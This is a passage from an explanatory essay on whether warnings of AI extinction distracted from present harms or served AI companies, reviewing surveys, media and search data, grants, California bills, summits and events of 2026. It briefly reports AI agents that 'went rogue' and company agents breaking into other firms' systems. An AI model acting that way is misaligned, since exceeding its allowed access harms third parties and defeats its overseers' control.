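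A bigger problem is that ratings don't force people to choose between concerns. Someone can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a legislature has limited time and must decide which bills to take up. Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms. Taken literally, this would mean they thought a threat to humanity's survival was about as significant as biased software, so the scale is probably a poor guide to priorities. The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't immediately make people dismiss present harms, but weak evidence about what people would give up if they had to choose.

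Häggström reports an earlier experiment, from 2023, in which a researcher named Friedrich found that people who first read about AI safety concerns were more willing to support action on present harms. Both this result and the rise in Study 1 fit the idea that alarm increases the total amount of attention.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did make people choose between messages. They are campaigners who take existential risk seriously and want the public to demand regulation, so they had good reason to hope that warnings of extinction would work. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which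 was the most compelling and which the least.

Jobs was the highest-scoring theme, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. People who fear extinction would then be spending their money to publicize present harms.

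Trippenbach and colleagues tested only persuasion. They did not check whether reading about extinction changed how people felt about jobs, so the test doesn't show whether one concern distracts from the other. It does count against the assumption that extinction always persuades people more than jobs do. It also casts some doubt on the idea that the fear spread because it is such a good story. But people can enjoy passing on a story without being moved to write to their representative, and the researchers asked only about writing to a representative.

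### What the press covers and funders pay for

Newspapers and foundations have to choose what to cover and fund, because front pages and grant budgets are limited. The largest count of press coverage is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). It covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and uses a language model to identify the harms each one mentioned. The model found harms in 16,312 of the articles. Societal risks were the most common of six categories, and existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones.

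Extinction therefore did not dominate coverage of AI's dangers over the whole period. The ranking is only a rough guide, because some articles get far more readers than others, and Allaham and colleagues could not retrieve about three quarters of the articles they had identified, many of which were behind paywalls. They also pooled nearly three years of coverage, including most of a year before ChatGPT, so the ranking might not show a few weeks in mid-2023 when extinction dominated the news. Testing whether extinction displaced coverage of present harms would require counting the articles on those harms week by week.

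Erich Grunewald tried something similar in late 2023, using internet searches, social media followers and grants instead of newspapers. Häggström relies on his analysis, as do Swoboda and colleagues. Grunewald worked in AI governance and acknowledged that he was closer to the people worried about existential risk than to their critics.

Grunewald used Google searches from January 2022 onward to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, people and organisations, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For most of them, he could not tell the effect from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose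 by 0.3. He warned that his model surely left out other causes, and that people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

Critics of AI companies also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023 than before. At least three had a sudden jump in followers around that time, including Whittaker, who had complained that a ghost story was hijacking attention.

Grants did not appear to be declining either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million for three years, compared with $570,000 for five years in 2021. On 1 November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but gave no timetable. Grunewald pointed out that foundations can take months to approve a grant, so a change in priorities might not have shown up yet. He thought the figures ruled out only the worst and most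 immediate damage.

The basic weakness of all these comparisons is that interest in every AI topic was growing. The Algorithmic Justice League might have received even more money if nobody had mentioned extinction, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether it would have. But people who claimed in mid-2023 that the warnings were already depriving other work of attention had no figures to support them, and the first figures anyone collected were evidence against the claim.

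Later search data also count against the claim. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the CAIS statement and afterwards. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero through more than two years of warnings about extinction. They rose in late August 2025, when press reports of a present harm, the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, led people to look up regulation.

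There is much less evidence on funding. Freire, Nahon and colleagues reviewed the dispute in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) and called it contested. They thought Hoes and Gilardi's experiments counted against a simple version of the claim about individuals, but they left open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, the choice of experts and institutions' agendas.

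### What governments regulate

Survey ratings and Google searches can't show what legislators would otherwise have done with their time. The most convincing argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms concerns rules that help with one danger and make another worse. Richards and colleagues gave the example of limits on releasing AI models openly. Such limits make sense to someone who fears a system beyond human control, but they could also make it harder for outsiders to inspect the models and protect the largest companies from competition. Legislators who followed Price's advice to deal with both kinds of risk together would still have to choose between them in a case like this.

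Governments have not consistently prioritised either present harms or extreme risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, while the British summit at Bletchley Park days later concentrated on extreme risks. By the Paris summit of 2025, policymakers had moved away from existential risk, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Brookings welcomed the change for now, arguing that resources were limited and other risks more urgent, but still wanted policymakers to understand the existential threat.

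## Whether the warnings served AI companies, and what governments did

Several of the people Heaven interviewed thought fear of extinction might help AI companies both to advertise their products and to steer regulators.

In the text that Low reposted, Chollet explained how the warnings serve as advertising. He said that leading AI firms need people to believe that AGI is coming and that those firms are the ones building it, and that frightening people is a good way to convince them that a product is powerful. Whittaker added that an executive who warns of a machine more powerful than human beings is also claiming to be its creator.

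Burrell suspected that the threat of real regulatory constraints had pushed people to take a position, and that warnings of existential risk let companies agree with worried regulators without losing business. She said a superintelligence that turns on humanity is "clearly not something that's happened yet", so a rule against one would not have reduced any company's sales in 2023. Myers West objected to safety as a narrow frame for policy for the same reason.

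In 2025 the AI Now Institute extended the argument to governments. It argued that promises of AGI attract the investment that pays for chips and data centers, while warnings make the same systems look all-powerful and feed the idea of an arms race in which the United States must keep dangerous tools away from China. The institute called the US government the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump, because it had helped with investment, executive power and a reluctance to regulate. The institute also observed that the people who talked most about existential risk had done as much as anyone to speed the industry up. OpenAI's founders, for example, wrote in 2015 about how much damage human-level AI could do, and the company later reportedly agreed with Microsoft to define AGI as AI that could earn $100 billion in profits.

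The usual reply is that many signatories of the warnings had nothing to sell. Bengio and Russell worked at universities, and Hinton had quit his job at Google. The pause letter also asked companies to stop their main work for six months, so it was probably not meant to promote them. Musk is a weaker example, since he had incorporated an AI company, xAI, about three weeks before the letter came out.

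Sceptics can have commercial motives too. Yann LeCun, who called the fear ridiculous, was chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave its models away and stood to lose from limits on open release. Any reason to distrust Altman's view because of his job applies equally to LeCun's.

### What each explanation predicts

If Burrell was right, companies should warn about AI in general terms but resist rules that affect what they sell, and governments should write laws about future risks while neglecting existing ones. If the executives were sincere, they should accept rules that cost them money and keep warning about AI even when doing so is no longer popular.

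Regulatory capture, in which companies shape their own regulation to benefit themselves, makes it harder to test whether the warnings served AI companies. A critic can call a company hypocritical if it opposes a bill and accuse it of capture if it supports one, so neither position would clear the company.

A fairer test of a company's sincerity is who pays for the rule it supports. Suppose that complying with a law costs any AI company $5 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a firm that takes in $10 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $10 million. The large firm might gladly pay that much to be rid of competitors. If the law exempts small companies, that advantage disappears. A big company's support for a law is therefore better evidence of sincerity when the law spares its smaller rivals, and better still when complying is expensive for the big company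 itself.

### Laws and summits from 2023 to 2025

The table lists the main measures in date order, including those of 2026.

| Date | Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Both extreme risks and present harms | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | Mostly extreme risks | A declaration with no binding rules |
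| August 2024 | EU AI Act comes into force | Both | Law, with duties phased in over several years |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Extreme risks | The governor vetoed it |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Extreme risks | Law |
| September 2026 | White House accord | AI companies' internal controls | Voluntary |
| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Extreme risks | Introduced in Congress, not law |
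| November 2026 | Local votes on data centers | Present harms | Voters opposed data centers almost everywhere |

Burrell's explanation fits OpenAI's behaviour in 2023 fairly well. On 16 May Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. Eight days later he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon took this back. On 20 June, the day after Heaven's article appeared, Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the act, which was already close to becoming law. The company had argued that general-purpose systems like its own should not automatically count as high-risk.

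Fear of existential risk reached senior politicians, but Biden's order covered far more than catastrophe. A critic wrote in Techdirt's *2023*, a look back at that year's AI panic, that existential risk had taken over AI regulation. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the CAIS sentence in a speech that September, and Bareis and colleagues cite her speech in arguing that stories of catastrophe were shaping policy. Biden's order required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to give the government their safety test results, but it also told agencies to deal with problems such as discrimination in housing.

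The Bletchley summit is better evidence for the critics. Of the four roundtables on risk, three dealt with extreme dangers: misuse of the most advanced models, unpredictable jumps in their abilities and loss of control over them. The fourth covered elections, bias, crime and inequality together.

The EU did the reverse of what Burrell feared. In April 2021, well before ChatGPT, the Commission had proposed the AI Act to regulate present uses of AI such as hiring software. Legislators kept those rules and added duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose a "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The order in which the duties took effect gives the critics' case more support, though. Those for powerful models began in August 2025, and three months later the Commission proposed delaying the rules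 on uses such as hiring by up to 16 months.

California offers the clearest test of the companies, because they had to take sides on particular bills there. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to plan how to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, be able to shut the model down, and undergo yearly outside audits. The bill would not have covered the models a typical start-up built, but opponents feared that it would discourage companies from releasing models openly.

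OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, including weaker powers for the state to act before any harm occurred. After getting many of them, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. Altman and Hassabis had called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, yet their companies opposed a bill meant to prevent catastrophes. They may have objected only to its details. Regulatory capture doesn't explain their opposition any better if the theory predicts that large companies will support rules that spare small rivals. The simplest explanation is that most of the companies didn't want to be regulated.

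SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, required much less. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and employees who raise concerns get legal protection. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's requirements by signing up to federal or European arrangements instead. Anthropic's endorsement is some evidence of sincerity, but it put little of the company's money at risk. The duty to publish a plan falls on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's revenue for a year.

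### The warnings fade

By the time of SB 53, the word "safety" had fallen out of favor in Washington and London. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. He also warned that when a big company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Whittaker might have agreed with that point, but Vance used it to argue for less regulation.

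Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would keep studying chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but it would not work on bias. So it did drop a present harm in favor of extreme risks, but it did so when politicians were talking about extinction less than before. The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms does not explain that very well.

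Altman's message changed with the politics. In May 2025, two years after asking senators to introduce licences, he told them that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. In August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favoured light regulation. The change fits Burrell's theory better than Chollet's, because warnings were less useful once the threat of regulation had receded, whereas OpenAI would have had reason to continue them if fear were its best advertisement.

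*Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a March podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, examined why people who had started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties had stopped talking about the end of the world.

According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, the Trump administration declared Anthropic a threat to the national security supply chain on 27 February 2026 and barred it from government contracts, after the company refused to let the government use its products for domestic surveillance and some autonomous weapons. A company that talked about extinction to avoid limits on its present business would probably not have given up government contracts over present uses of its products. The dispute counts against the idea that Anthropic cared only about remote dangers, though it does not show what its executives believed about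 extinction.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that he had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Solnit (2026) reproduced the post in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*. Coxon said in the post that this was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers toned down their language for the press and were more frightened in private.

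Chollet's theory predicts the opposite, since people who use fear as advertising should sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon's account is one man's testimony, but some of his colleagues supported it. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling a superintelligence, which a company would be unlikely to advertise.

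In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the critic Gary Marcus (2026) thought the prediction absurd but defended Coxon against rumours, such as the unsupported claim that he was a Democratic operative. Marcus's view of Coxon is sensible, because Coxon was well placed to describe what people at the two companies believed but much less able to show that they were right. Ball suggested that the industry's leaders now seem to believe their own myth about creating machines beyond ordinary understanding. If so, they are sincere, but they may still be wrong, and self-interest may still influence their beliefs.

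Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that a similar message from Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Another researcher's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 had drawn about 1 million. Because the argument had barely changed, Lichtenberg looked to the audience for an explanation. Polls had found majority opposition to data centers since February and March, and in a recent survey 77 per cent of respondents worried that data centers would raise electricity prices. People already angry at AI companies were perhaps more ready to believe that those companies might kill them.

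That would reverse the distraction claim, since a present harm would be drawing attention to extinction. Lichtenberg also suggested an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it.

Within a week, Altman, Amodei and Musk had all called for slower AI development. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replied that they did not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He also suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

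Sacks makes a good point about permission, but he ignores competition. A company that slows down alone may let its rivals overtake it, so even a frightened executive has a reason to keep going and to want a rule for everyone. But OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September because of safety concerns, so companies could evidently take some action without a law.

### Distraction again, and an answer from the left

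The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the industry, told WIRED that the talk of doom was meant to distract people. In a passage that Moskovitz (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Gebru compared AI agents that "went rogue" to a bridge that falls down, saying that people ask who built the bridge so badly rather than why it decided to collapse.

Her comparison is a strong argument for holding companies responsible, whether or not extinction is likely. An engineer who believed that a bridge might fall would also want to know who built it. But the law mostly makes a builder pay after a collapse, and that would be little help after an extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

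In The Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that it did not matter what the executives believed. She said existential risk was a convenient subject for them just as Americans were turning against data centers and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. She also raised the possibility that the warnings were hype to attract investment, though she noted that AI stocks had fallen during the alarm. The short fall counts against that explanation but does not refute it.

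The same day, the left-wing magazine The Nation published the opposite case. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. He relied on that summer's incidents, including disclosures from Anthropic and Meta that their own agents had broken into other companies' systems. Futrelle saw fear of extinction as a reason to restrain the companies. Lennard wanted them restrained too, so the two disagreed partly about whether frightening people about the future helps to win rules or gives executives a way to avoid them.

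The first result favoured Lennard. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that nobody could enforce it in court. The companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. Amodei also signed, but said that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion".

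Two days later Gebru accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves and escape liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). The accord supports her claim about self-regulation. It is weaker evidence that the warnings brought self-regulation about, because Trump, who had promised that same day never to stifle the technology, might have offered the companies a voluntary deal whatever they said.

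The conservative columnist Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, rejected Gebru's term "regulatory capture". He argued that companies capture rules somebody else made, and that big business had created these rules itself. In October, Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that politicians had come to see AI executives as a serious liability.

### The proposals of November 2026

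In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law for the most advanced AI companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies prove their safeguards before building more capable systems. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had asked the same day for strict limits.

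Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the possibility that the companies wanted rules to protect their position and keep out new competitors.

Parts of the plan could keep competitors out. Rich companies can more easily afford audits and resident evaluators, and if all the leading companies wait equally long, their ranking stays the same. But the waiting period would mostly slow the leaders and give the companies behind them time to catch up. The power to block training is harder still to explain as regulatory capture, because Amodei would be handing it to a government that had declared his company a security threat nine months earlier. His proposal is better evidence of sincerity than his endorsement of SB 53, although supporting a law that may never pass requires little sacrifice.

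The warnings might also lead to regulation that AI companies did not want. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argued that this would cover existing products. Burrell had expected talk of superintelligence not to affect companies' current business, but the bill might make some of that business illegal.

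Voters, meanwhile, had restricted the industry for more ordinary reasons. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and opposed the data centers in nearly all of them. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. The vote followed eight weeks of headlines about extinction, and some people may have voted against data centers because they feared superintelligence, but polls had shown majority opposition months before Coxon resigned.
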